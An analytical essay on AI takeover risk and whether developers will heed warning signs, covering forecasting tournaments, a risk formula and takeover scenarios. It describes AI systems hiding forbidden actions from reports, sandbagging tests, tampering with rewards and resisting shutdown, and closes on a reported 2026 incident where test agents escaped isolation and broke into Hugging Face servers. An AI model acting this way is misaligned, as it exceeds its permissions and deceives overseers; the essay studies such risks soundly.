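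In three public lectures that November, Christiano argued that developers should probably slow down immediately. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. His earlier estimate of 10% to 20% allowed for whatever precautions people would take, so the two are not directly comparable. But he thought the risk was exceptionally high even with realistic policies, partly because models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

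He did not expect technical limits to provide the delay. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years. He described a surge of AI discoveries in mathematics that October as "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people. The discoveries harmed nobody, so they were a warning sign in the sense used here. He was alarmed that AI research might speed up in the same way.

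His argument for acting early also changed what he asked of developers. In 2023 he wanted companies to commit to pausing when they reached a danger they could not manage. By the November 2026 podcast, he doubted that they could safely wait that long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him explaining that a company might build a very powerful system, delay its release for safety reasons, and then have the system or the methods behind it stolen. He also thought that developers' risk assessment methods were probably too immature to show them when things were starting to go wrong. He therefore wanted them to pause progress on the most advanced AI while they could still choose when to stop, and to wait until their security and alignment methods were ready.

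## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: what forecasters assumed about caution

Cotra, Yudkowsky and Christiano each gave their own view of how developers would behave. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, collected estimates from 169 people who disagreed widely about AI. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October and also covered nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. Participants estimated the probability of disaster, but the headline questions did not require them to state their assumptions about AI developers. Those assumptions appear only in their written arguments.

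### How the tournament worked

About half the participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts on the risks in question. Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, in the institute's post on AI risk, reverses these numbers, apparently by mistake, because her own table has answers from 88 superforecasters. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

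Over the tournament's four stages, participants made their own forecasts and refined them in teams. Each team wrote a rationale summarizing its members' main arguments for higher and lower numbers. The institute gave prizes for good rationales and tested bonus payments for people who both persuaded others and predicted others' forecasts well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill so that the two groups would agree on good predictions.

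The institute used a method called reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030, because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades. Participants gave their own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They scored higher the closer those predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts. For example, a participant who believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone but expects the superforecasters' median to be 1% can report both numbers honestly. If the median turns out to be 1.2%, she scores well whatever happens in 2100.

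The method rewards people for understanding those who disagree with them. Hadshar cites evidence that people who do well at it also tend to do well at short-range forecasting, but it is unclear whether this holds for long-range forecasting. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other's thinking.

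### The medians

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant the human population falling below 5,000. The table shows the median probability that AI would cause each by 2100, both for everyone who answered and for the 20% of each group with the best reciprocal scores.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Superforecasters, best fifth | AI experts, best fifth |
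|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 1.82% | 3% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 0.088% | 0.24% |

The AI experts' medians were five to eight times the superforecasters'. The best-scoring experts, of whom there were only five, were much closer to the superforecasters.

These definitions make the figures hard to compare with the other accounts. If AI systems took permanent control of the world but killed few people, the outcome would be neither a catastrophe nor an extinction under the tournament's definitions, although Carlsmith would consider it the worst kind of failure. Much of Christiano's slow drift would not qualify either. The questions also covered deaths from any use of AI, including a nuclear war started on bad advice from a military system, so a developer could prevent every takeover and still leave some of this risk in place.

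The low medians partly reflect doubt that very advanced AI would arrive early enough to cause extinction by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had appeared by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as deeply. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% in the tournament to 1% under this assumption. The median among the AI experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%.

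Even when superforecasters assumed AGI would be built, they typically thought that humanity had a 99% chance of surviving the century. Doubt about whether AGI would be built therefore cannot explain that figure. They might have expected people to be careful, or AI to be harmless without much care, or extinction to be very hard to bring about.

The superforecasters still considered AI risk a priority despite their low estimates of it. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI.

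### Why the medians do not measure caution

None of the AI questions that Hadshar discusses is about developer restraint. She also notes that the tournament had no conditional questions about extinction from AI, so forecasters were not asked, for instance, how likely extinction would be if a leading company caught its system deceiving testers and stopped work. One question was about the cost of the most expensive training run. A general pause would hold that cost down, but so would a shortage of money or chips.

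Forecasters with opposite views of developers could therefore give the same answer. One might see a 2% chance that anyone will build an AI able to kill everyone, but a 19% chance that it would do so if built, because she thinks companies are reckless. Another might see a 76% chance that someone will build it, but a 0.5% chance that it would kill everyone, because he trusts companies and governments to respond. Both would report 0.38%, the superforecasters' median.

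Many of the reasons for low extinction forecasts had nothing to do with caution. Several teams pointed out that it would be hard to reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. Two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to peoples with no outside contact. One team compared remote villagers to raccoons, which it did not expect an AI to exterminate because they would pose little or no threat. A forecaster persuaded by these arguments could expect developers to ignore every warning and still put the probability of extinction close to zero. The catastrophe forecast is a slightly better guide to expected caution, since survivors in remote places would do little to keep the death toll below 10% of humanity. But it also depends on how soon forecasters expected powerful AI to arrive and how powerful they expected it to be.

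One participant recalled in a comment on Hadshar's post that perhaps an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's chain of premises and put in their own numbers. Anyone who did so had to estimate explicitly, for the fourth premise, how likely people were to respond to warnings so badly that a trillion-dollar failure happened. The tournament's medians do not separate that estimate from the rest.

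The same participant suspected that Carlsmith's method tends to produce answers of around 5%, because people cannot properly imagine each step in a long chain and so their probabilities drift towards 50%. The arithmetic makes this plausible, since six premises at 60% each give just under 5%, and six at 50% give about 1.6%. When Good Judgment later had superforecasters review Carlsmith's premises one at a time, they were far more hopeful than he was about the two that depend most on people's response. That review is stronger evidence that superforecasters expect an adequate response than the XPT medians are, although the two premises also depend on what the AI systems can do.

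### The arguments about caution

Hadshar's post quotes the team rationales at length. The rationales show what participants argued, but seldom how many agreed or how much an argument changed anyone's forecast.

The more optimistic members of one team expected people to be "cognizant of the risks of AI" and so to prevent many of the imagined disasters. Another team observed that AI safety had become a popular subject and would probably keep growing. It added that forecasters tend to underestimate defence when they have no past cases to go by.

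Others thought people would discount the threat because it was so strange. One forecaster wrote that even those who believed in it might not prioritize it, because everyone already has car accidents and cancer to worry about. A third team thought safety research was falling behind. It cited a forecasting contest run by the company Hypermind, in which forecasters had underestimated AI progress on most tests but overestimated it on the one test related to safety. The team called this an isolated example.

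People can also miss a danger they are looking for. One team imagined a military programme with lax safety rules that builds a self-improving computer virus. The virus conceals its progress and passes its test, so the developers learn very little from the result, as with Cotra's Alex. It then decides to prove itself in a real attack, which it launches on 1 May under cover of the military parades.

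Participants disagreed about how much control people would hand over to AI. Those with low forecasts said that a person would always stay in the loop, and that nobody would give AI sole authority over nuclear weapons. One saw no reason to give AI that authority, because nuclear warfare already involves delays that would cancel any gain in speed, while a misread sensor could be disastrous. Others replied that people would hand over vital systems for efficiency and convenience. Armed forces were already looking for faster ways to decide how to respond to a suspected nuclear attack, and might wrongly conclude that AI was less likely than a person to launch by mistake.

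This dispute is mostly about AI companies' customers. A developer may withhold a dangerous system, but it has less control over whether a general connects an ordinary AI system to an early-warning network.

The optimists on one team thought that regulation and control would develop "if/when AI become a risk", while the team's pessimists did not seem to think regulation was possible. A forecaster on another team suggested that only some countries would need to act, because those where most AGI researchers want to live could pass laws steering research in safer directions. The same forecaster hoped for a law against training AI systems to optimise humans. This is a partial answer to Yudkowsky's argument that one company's restraint achieves nothing, since such a law would bind many developers at once. It would work only if talented researchers stayed where the law applied and work elsewhere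 remained too weak to be dangerous.

The quoted forecasters who discussed commercial pressure all thought it increased the danger. One saw a significant risk in large corporations, whose main goal is to make money, sponsoring and building AI. Another wrote that people, nations and companies have a "powerful" drive to profit in the short term, at the risk of future generations' lives. None of the quoted passages includes Carlsmith's counterargument that a company can lose a great deal of money by selling something dangerous.

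Some participants expected that people could correct a failure after it began. Developers might give each system a narrow function, build in fail-safes, or use some AI systems to check others. If these safeguards failed and an AI set out to kill everyone, it would first need control of chip supplies, mines and robot factories. One team thought people would try to destroy these while the AI was still acquiring them, and noted the military strength of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan.

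The AI expert on another team argued that noticing a fault could itself cause the disaster. If an AI found that tampering with its reward was easier than earning it, people who noticed would want to reprogram it or shut it down. The AI would know this and could protect its reward only by stopping them, which would probably be catastrophic. Cotra made much the same argument about the last stage of her story. This argument assumes that the AI is already strong enough to resist, whereas the optimists were thinking of systems that people could still switch off.

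Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether people would have enough time to respond. One team wrote that companies and society might not be ready if quadrupling the size of a model unexpectedly produced AGI. Others doubted that people could act quickly enough to rein in a system that was suddenly out of control, or that they would get many more chances if the first attempt at safety failed. One team added that "all it takes is one careless actor", which is also Yudkowsky's central argument.

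As a group, the optimists relied less on developers than on lawmakers, armed forces and the people who operate dangerous equipment. They mostly imagined a timely response once the danger was visible. This differs from Cotra's assumption that companies race ahead, but the two are compatible, because a forecaster could accept that companies will never pause by choice and still give a low risk estimate, expecting somebody else to stop them.

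### Effort, anchoring and selection

Several participants thought little of the discussion. One, who wrote as magic9mushroom, said that only about a third of the group took part and that the discussion was barely better than ordinary internet conversation. The same participant said that one member believed humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another had seen forecasters give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A third had a better experience and thought the best discussions came in the later stages.

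Medians give some protection against careless answers, because a few absurd ones hardly move the middle of a group of 88. They help less if most people answered quickly and carelessly. A handful of careless answers would matter more among the AI experts, since there were only 30 of them.

Peter McCluskey, who also questioned how far ahead Cotra's Alex would plan, took part as a superforecaster. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions and would have preferred to focus on a few, such as when unaligned AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, as earlier progress had been, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He wondered whether most changes of mind were "the blind leading the blind".

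Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, may have affected both groups. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and one commenter thought the experts had been reluctant to move far from them. A participant called Dogiv, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected instead that earlier figures had held estimates down. Dogiv thought people treated the philosopher Toby Ord's 10%, and Carlsmith's similar figure, as the most extreme respectable opinion and did not want to exceed it.

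The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the general public shows how strongly the presentation of a question can affect estimates. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question used percentages and 1 in 15 million when it used odds and gave different examples. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee writing in a personal capacity expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still matter for a forecast of 0.38%.

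The most serious complaint about the experts is selection bias. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas. Members of the effective altruism movement had also been reading and debating Cotra, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Carlsmith. Some of the experts may have got their opinions from these writers, so the experts' 3% is weak independent support for the writers' views.

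It is also unclear which group knew more about caution. A commenter argued that forecasting extinction is partly geopolitics, because it means judging whether humanity would lose a struggle, and that superforecasters understand geopolitics better than software experts do. That seems right for judging how states would respond to a disaster. But superforecasters have no such advantage in judging what happens inside a company when a test goes badly, which someone who has worked there may know well.

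Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives for sharing their best arguments. They think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

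### Sceptics and concerned experts in 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and more time. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned participants were all experts referred by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks they read, held video calls and looked for cruxes, meaning questions with answers by 2030 that would most change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Afterwards each side could summarise the other's arguments well, which is evidence against low effort being the cause of their disagreement.

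Sceptical and concerned participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so they had evidently expected a weaker response.

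The groups hardly differed on whether powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics saw a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group saw an 88% chance. The institute found that they disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how adequately society would respond to the danger. Because caution was one of several disagreements, a sceptic could forecast a very low risk without expecting much caution.

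Time matters so much to the argument because the two groups expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future at very different dates. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Counting from 2023, the earlier date left people 22 years to notice and correct problems, while the later one left more than four centuries, in which even slow and clumsy institutions might learn a good deal.

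Yet the sceptics put a 30% chance on AI causing extinction, halving the population or making life miserable at some point in the next thousand years, compared with the concerned group's 40%. Their low forecast for 2100 mostly reflects an expectation that the world changes slowly, not confidence that people will keep AI under control indefinitely.

One of the best cruxes was whether a warning sign would appear by 2030, with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group finding that an AI could do things such as copy itself independently and avoid shutdown. The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would move them. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress produced no such finding. Yet participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair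 from the two groups only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If thoughtful people who have spent weeks on the subject expect to stay so far apart after seeing the result, a company's board and its critics may well stay far apart too.

### Questions about warning shots

The institute had meanwhile been looking for better questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023 about which events would most change their estimate that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters judged how informative these were. A question scores well if its answer would change a forecast a lot and either answer is plausible. On this scale, learning whether AI causes extinction would score 100%.

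Some of these questions ask about warning shots, and two of them build people's response into the wording:

- AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual. This scored 6.34%, the highest of the questions that McCaslin and colleagues compared with popular ones from forecasting websites.
- By 2030, AI systems in some country deprive people of basic freedoms or property, for example by keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months. This scored 3.55%.
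- By 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, because it has sought power, for example by hacking, copying itself or manipulating people. This scored 1.59%.

By comparison, the best of the popular questions scored 0.28%, and one about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13%. Small differences mean little because the scores come from only eight people making difficult judgments, often very quickly. The scores measure how much the forecasters would learn from an answer, not how likely they thought the event was.

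The high score for deaths followed by an ineffectual response suggests that how people handle a disaster matters a great deal to superforecasters, including those who think extinction is unlikely. The question is close to Carlsmith's fourth premise, but it combines the deaths with the failure to respond, so its score does not show how much each contributes.

Of these three questions, the one about a power-seeking AI comes closest to addressing developer restraint. The answer is "yes" only if developers try to stop the AI, so it would be "no" if they ignored an AI that sought power, just as it would if all AI systems behaved perfectly. A forecaster who gave a low probability might be very confident that AI will behave well, or might strongly doubt that companies would act if it didn't. To separate the two, the researchers would have to ask how likely such behaviour is, and then how likely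 developers are to act once they see it.

A warning shot can raise or lower a forecast of disaster. It shows that AI is more dangerous than many people thought, but it may also frighten them into acting. The concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration would have lowered their estimate of disaster if AI had first done a certain amount of damage, which makes sense if they expected the damage to prompt people to act.

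### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check the forecasts for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

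| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all resolved questions. Neither beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. Participants' accuracy also had no significant link to how much risk they saw by 2100, so these results give little reason to trust either the pessimists or the optimists about extinction.

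The superforecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. This matters for the argument of those optimists who expected regulation to develop when AI became a risk, because they assumed there would be time for it. If the superforecasters were equally wrong about the following decades, lawmakers and safety researchers will have less time than the forecasts of low risk assumed.

The climate questions offer weaker evidence, that participants expected the world to do more than it did about a danger it already recognised. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity was also much more expensive than either group had forecast. These errors may only show that new machinery is hard to build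 cheaply, and a company needs no new machinery to withhold an AI system. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a remedy will arrive soon after people agree that they need one.

The resolved questions covered weapons, energy, carbon capture and progress in AI, so they did not test how developers respond to danger. A superforecaster who now accepts that AGI will arrive by 2070 could move from the group's earlier 0.225% to its conditional forecast of 1%. Whether to go higher would depend partly on how AI companies and governments behave when a system does something alarming, which forecasters in 2022 had almost no chance to observe.

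## The four models compared on one warning sign

Suppose a company is testing its strongest AI system on a closed network. Engineers block its access to the internet and ask it to repair some software. They later learn from the logs that the system found an administrator's password, opened a forbidden connection, downloaded what it needed, and left all of this out of its report. Nobody is hurt, and the engineers close the connection within the hour.

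This is a warning sign but not a warning shot, and people could reasonably disagree about what it means. The system may only have been persistent about its task, or it may work around people whenever they stand in its way. Cotra urged AI companies to settle such questions in advance, because the same observation may alarm some researchers and reassure others.

### What would happen next

Cotra gives nearly the same example. She would expect the company to train the behaviour away and release the system in good faith. She would then expect the next bypass to happen when nobody could reverse it.

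Yudkowsky would expect little from any response by this company. Retraining would produce what MIRI's edition of his list calls "not-particularly-coherent local patches", which he expects to break in a much more intelligent system. If the company shelved the system, he would expect another developer to build something similar within a few years.

In Christiano's stories, the company repairs the fault properly. Regulators demand independent logs, other developers adopt them, and bypasses of this kind stop. Customers then trust the systems with more work, until one system finds a method that no log records. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano compares such defences to immune systems and writes that they work only while the defender understands more than the AI system it is trying to suppress.

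The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) does not indicate how developers would respond, because nobody asked its forecasters about a case like this and their written arguments support opposite conclusions.

| Model | Does a warning come? | Do developers act? | Does the action work? | Does it hold across developers? | Is deployment near-certain? | Stipulated, argued or forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
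| Cotra | Perhaps | They retrain but never pause | Probably not, because the system learns to wait | Outside her story, she doubts it | Yes | Stipulated; she argues that retraining fails |
| Yudkowsky | For some problems, but many appear too late | Some do | Not for the most capable systems | No, short of a worldwide halt | Yes, sooner or later | Argued |
| Christiano's stories | Yes, often | Yes, with repairs | At first, but not once people lose track | Repairs spread, but a halt does not | Yes, by small steps | Stipulated for the story; his forecasts are separate |
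| XPT | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Forecast of the outcome only |

One company's refusal to deploy its system would therefore count differently against each "yes" in the table. It would not refute Cotra's conditional claim, but it would show that her premise did not describe that company. Its effect on Yudkowsky's argument would depend on what the other developers were doing. The refusal would not fit Christiano's stories very well, but it would fit his 2022 forecast that developers would accept some delay.

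### The four questions as a formula

A formula can show how the four questions about warnings combine. Let P be the probability of catastrophe if developers never hold back. The other terms are probabilities too, and each assumes that the steps before it have succeeded:

- s: a warning sign appears in time and developers recognise it
- r: they act on it
- f: their action removes the danger, and not just the visible symptom
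- h: the restraint holds across all developers for long enough

Restraint prevents the catastrophe only if all four steps succeed, so:

Remaining risk = P × (1 − s·r·f·h)

The table works this out for P = 0.5. The numbers are only illustrative, and none of the four models supplies them.

| Values of s, r, f and h | s·r·f·h | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.469 |
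| The same, but a warning is certain (s = 1) | 0.090 | 0.455 |
| The same, but developers certainly act (r = 1) | 0.105 | 0.448 |
| The same, but restraint certainly holds (h = 1) | 0.126 | 0.437 |
| The same, but the action certainly works (f = 1) | 0.210 | 0.395 |
| 0.9 for all four | 0.656 | 0.172 |

In the first row, a warning is likely and developers will probably act on it, yet restraint removes only about a sixteenth of the risk, which falls from 0.5 to about 0.47. Making any one step certain still leaves the risk at almost 0.4 or more. With all four values at 0.9, the risk falls to about 0.17, or roughly one chance in six.

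People who would rather wait for clearer evidence before slowing AI development are relying on all four steps. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* similarly distinguishes between a warning shot happening and succeeding. It attributes the wish for more evidence partly to the large gap between the harm AI does now and the harm people fear from later systems.

### Which term is near zero

In Cotra's case, whether f or r is the low term depends on what counts as acting. If retraining counts, her company acts, and f is near zero. If only a pause counted, r would be zero by assumption. The remaining risk is the same either way, but better training methods could raise f, while raising r would require companies to be willing to stop.

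Cotra also gives a reason to expect f to fall over time. Many safety faults shrink as systems improve, because a better system more easily understands what its developers want and does it in new situations. She argues that seeking reward at people's expense is different, because a system that applies its training well to new situations will also be better at seeking reward this way.

Of the terms, Yudkowsky puts h nearest zero. He also puts f low for powerful systems, so a better agreement between companies would not be enough if it only spread a faulty repair. A complete worldwide halt would raise both terms, because it works even if nobody knows how to repair the system.

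None of the terms starts near zero in Christiano's stories. People see the faults, act on them and make repairs that work. But f falls sharply once the systems' work is too complicated to follow, and h is low for a halt because no country wants to fall behind. Christiano was more hopeful about alignment than *Another (outer) alignment failure story* suggests.

The individual terms can't be worked out from the XPT medians, but the formula limits them. A superforecaster who accepted P = 0.5 and gave the group's median of 0.38% for extinction would need the product of the four terms to be about 0.992, or roughly 99.8% for each if they are equal. Nothing in the published team arguments suggests that much confidence in developers. If all four terms were 0.9, which is still generous, the same forecast would imply a P of only about 1.1%. So if developers have only one chance to respond, most of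 the superforecasters' optimism must come from a low P.

### Agreeing about developers but not about risk

Two people can have the same opinion of how AI companies behave and still disagree greatly about the danger. If both accept the values in the first row of the table, but one puts P at 0.5 and the other at 0.01, they would estimate the remaining risk at about 47% and 0.9%.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came fairly close to this in 2022. Both thought some developers would take the danger seriously, and both doubted the world would agree about it in time. Yet Christiano's 2021 figure for the expected loss from misaligned AI was 10% or 20%, while Yudkowsky thought humanity was on course to die. They disagreed mainly about how much researchers could learn from weaker systems and how much a short delay would achieve. Christiano did not consider his figure small, and told Filan that humanity could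 not take many losses of 20% before it had no potential left (five in succession would leave about a third).

Two models can also have the same ending despite different assumptions about how developers respond. Cotra's company takes only basic precautions, while the society in Christiano's 2021 story makes one competent repair after another, yet both stories end in an AI takeover.

Estimates can also match for different reasons. Suppose Anna sets P at 0.5 and all four terms at 0.9, while Ben sets P at 0.18 and uses the lower values from the first row. Both put the remaining risk at about 17%, but Anna is relying on developers, while Ben is relying on the technology being fairly safe. If a company then ignores an obvious warning and both cut r to a third of its former value, Anna's estimate rises to 39%. Ben's rises only to about 18%, because he never expected developers' restraint to reduce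 the risk much.

### Where the formula fails

The formula allows for only one warning, but developers may get many. If ten independent warnings each gave a 6.3% chance of successful restraint, the remaining risk would fall from about 47% to 26%. With all four terms at 0.9, five independent warnings would reduce the risk to 0.24%, which is below the superforecasters' median for extinction. A superforecaster could therefore start from a high P and still arrive at a low risk estimate if she expected people to get several good chances to respond.

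But the warnings would not be independent. A company that dismissed one bypass because it was in a hurry would probably be in a hurry at the next one too. Systems may also change in response to the repairs. If each failed repair halved the chance of another visible warning, even an unlimited series of opportunities would leave the risk at about 0.44. In 2019, Christiano described one way visible warnings could become rarer. He noted that if people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining influence.

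People also learn. After several bypasses, a company might hire better security staff, and a legislature might require outside tests. These changes would raise the later values of r, f and h. Whether a series of warnings makes people safer depends largely on whether people learn faster than the systems do, which a single set of probabilities cannot show.

A warning also changes P. Once the engineers have found the forbidden connection, s is 1 for that event, and the first row's risk falls slightly, from 0.469 to 0.455. But the discovery is also evidence that the system is dangerous. If the engineers raise P from 0.5 to 0.6 in response, the remaining risk rises to about 0.55.

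Finally, the formula treats restraint as either complete or absent, while developers can delay a release, limit it to a few customers or remove some of the system's abilities. If successful restraint removed only half of the risk, the remaining risk with all four terms at 0.9 would be 0.34 instead of 0.17. Restraint could even increase the risk if it gave the lead to a more reckless developer, as Cotra and Karnofsky feared.

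### How warnings and competition affect each other

Two comparisons of takeover scenarios from September 2021 show that the terms also depend on one another. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) examined seven scenarios, including both of Christiano's 2019 failures and his 2021 story. They sorted the scenarios mainly by how suddenly AI improves, how many systems take over, and what goals those systems have. They also asked how strong competition would have to be to explain why people kept deploying dangerous systems after warning shots.

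Their answer starts with the goals people train the systems to pursue. If a goal is a fairly good substitute for what people want, training discourages most visible harm, so there are few accidents. This happens in Christiano's slow drift, where people would carry on even without extreme competition. In Andrew Critch's story of automated companies, the goal is simply to produce more, and training does little to discourage harm. Accidents are more frequent and more severe, so companies would continue only if competition were much fiercer.

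This reasoning assumes that companies deploy systems too limited to foresee that an accident would get them shut down. One author noted below the post that more far-sighted systems might cause very few accidents. The colluding factory and auditors in Christiano's 2021 story, for example, would have waited because they would have expected to be caught. Then s would be low, and people could carry on even without much competitive pressure because they would have seen no reason to stop.

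*Investigating AI Takeover Scenarios* took the comparison further. Clarke and Martin shared it with the first post under the title *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?* (2021). If AI gains power very suddenly, a writer only has to explain why somebody built it, because nobody has time to respond. If the takeover lasts for years, people do have time, so the writer also has to explain why their response is so weak that many go on deploying dangerous systems.

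In a survey cited in the first post, AI safety and governance researchers assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among possible causes. On average, they gave 16% to a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, 18% to Christiano's slow drift and 16% to his influence-seeking systems. They assigned the remaining half or so to war, misuse and other scenarios. Christiano's two failures together received about twice as much as the sudden takeover, so many of these researchers evidently took seriously a catastrophe that people would have time to see coming.

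#### When repairs make things worse

The second post adds a variable, "hackability", which is how far people can make AI safe by correcting one fault at a time. It corresponds roughly to f. In the formula, risk falls steadily as f rises, but Martin and Clarke argue that the middle of the range may be the most dangerous.

If case-by-case repairs always work, developers can keep correcting their systems until they are safe. If repairs never work, accidents continue, and people may become frightened enough to stop. In the middle case, repairs work on weak systems but fail on strong ones. Each success gives people more confidence, so they deploy more systems and hand over more decisions before the repairs stop working. The authors think current training methods probably lead to this middle case, though they describe the question as uncertain.

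A company that dealt competently with the bypass might therefore only postpone the trouble until its systems were more powerful, while a clumsier company might let the accidents get worse until governments imposed a moratorium. This doesn't justify bad repairs, because accidents do damage of their own. The same author pointed out that AI advisers might mislead politicians, or autonomous weapons might malfunction, leaving governments with less public trust and less ability to cooperate. In one scenario in the posts, a series of such disasters weakens society so much that fairly modest AI systems can take over.

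#### What competition explains

The two posts contradict each other about how strong competition is in Christiano's 2021 story. The first concludes that it must be stronger than in his slow-drift story, because people see more accidents and still do not stop. The second concludes that it must be weaker, because people put more effort into repairs.

Both inferences make sense if competition affects repairs and halts differently. A company under moderate pressure may pay for better logs, which also make its product more attractive, but still refuse to stop selling it. A single measure of competitive pressure cannot represent both decisions. The formula has the same weakness unless its user first specifies the kind of restraint, because r and h could be high for a repair and close to zero for a halt.

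Martin and Clarke suggest judging a scenario partly by how many choices have to go wrong. A scenario is less plausible if disaster requires many separate mistakes, and more plausible if the outcome hardly changes when people choose differently. Yudkowsky's scenario has an advantage by this test because one developer's decision can be enough to cause disaster. Christiano's stories require many companies and governments to carry on, but those decisions are not really separate. If competition pushes them all in the same direction, many bad decisions may be only a little less likely than one.

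The second post also weighs two historical comparisons. The hopeful one is with nuclear weapons. It would have been very strange for the United States and the Soviet Union to use them in every war where they offered a temporary advantage, and it might be just as strange for companies to keep deploying AI after a series of worsening accidents. The authors think this comparison fits only if a smaller version of the disaster has already happened, the harm follows quickly from the decision, and people are sure beforehand that deployment would be catastrophic.

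The bypass on the test network meets none of these conditions. It harmed nobody, a patient system might behave well for years after release, and the engineers can't confidently say that it is dangerous.

The other comparison is with climate change. Expecting nobody to take shortcuts with AI would be like expecting the world to have stopped burning additional fossil fuels when the first plausible evidence of warming appeared in the 1960s. Martin and Clarke think that how relevant this comparison is depends on how long after the profits the damage comes, and on how much of it falls on people other than the developer. The company with the forbidden connection in its logs could start earning money from the system as soon as it released it, while most of the harm from a later disaster would fall on everyone else. A strong public backlash could change the company's calculation, and they note that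 this might come from other harms, such as widespread unemployment, before many people had heard of a bypass in a test.

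## How developers responded to the agent break-ins of 2026

The engineers in the last example closed a forbidden connection within the hour. In July 2026, OpenAI took much longer to notice that AI agents it was testing (systems that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps) had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, and ran them with weaker safeguards than the versions its customers use. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and offline, but they left messages for one another on a shared internal service, reached the internet and took control of some of Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's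 research clusters. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release drove most of the attack.

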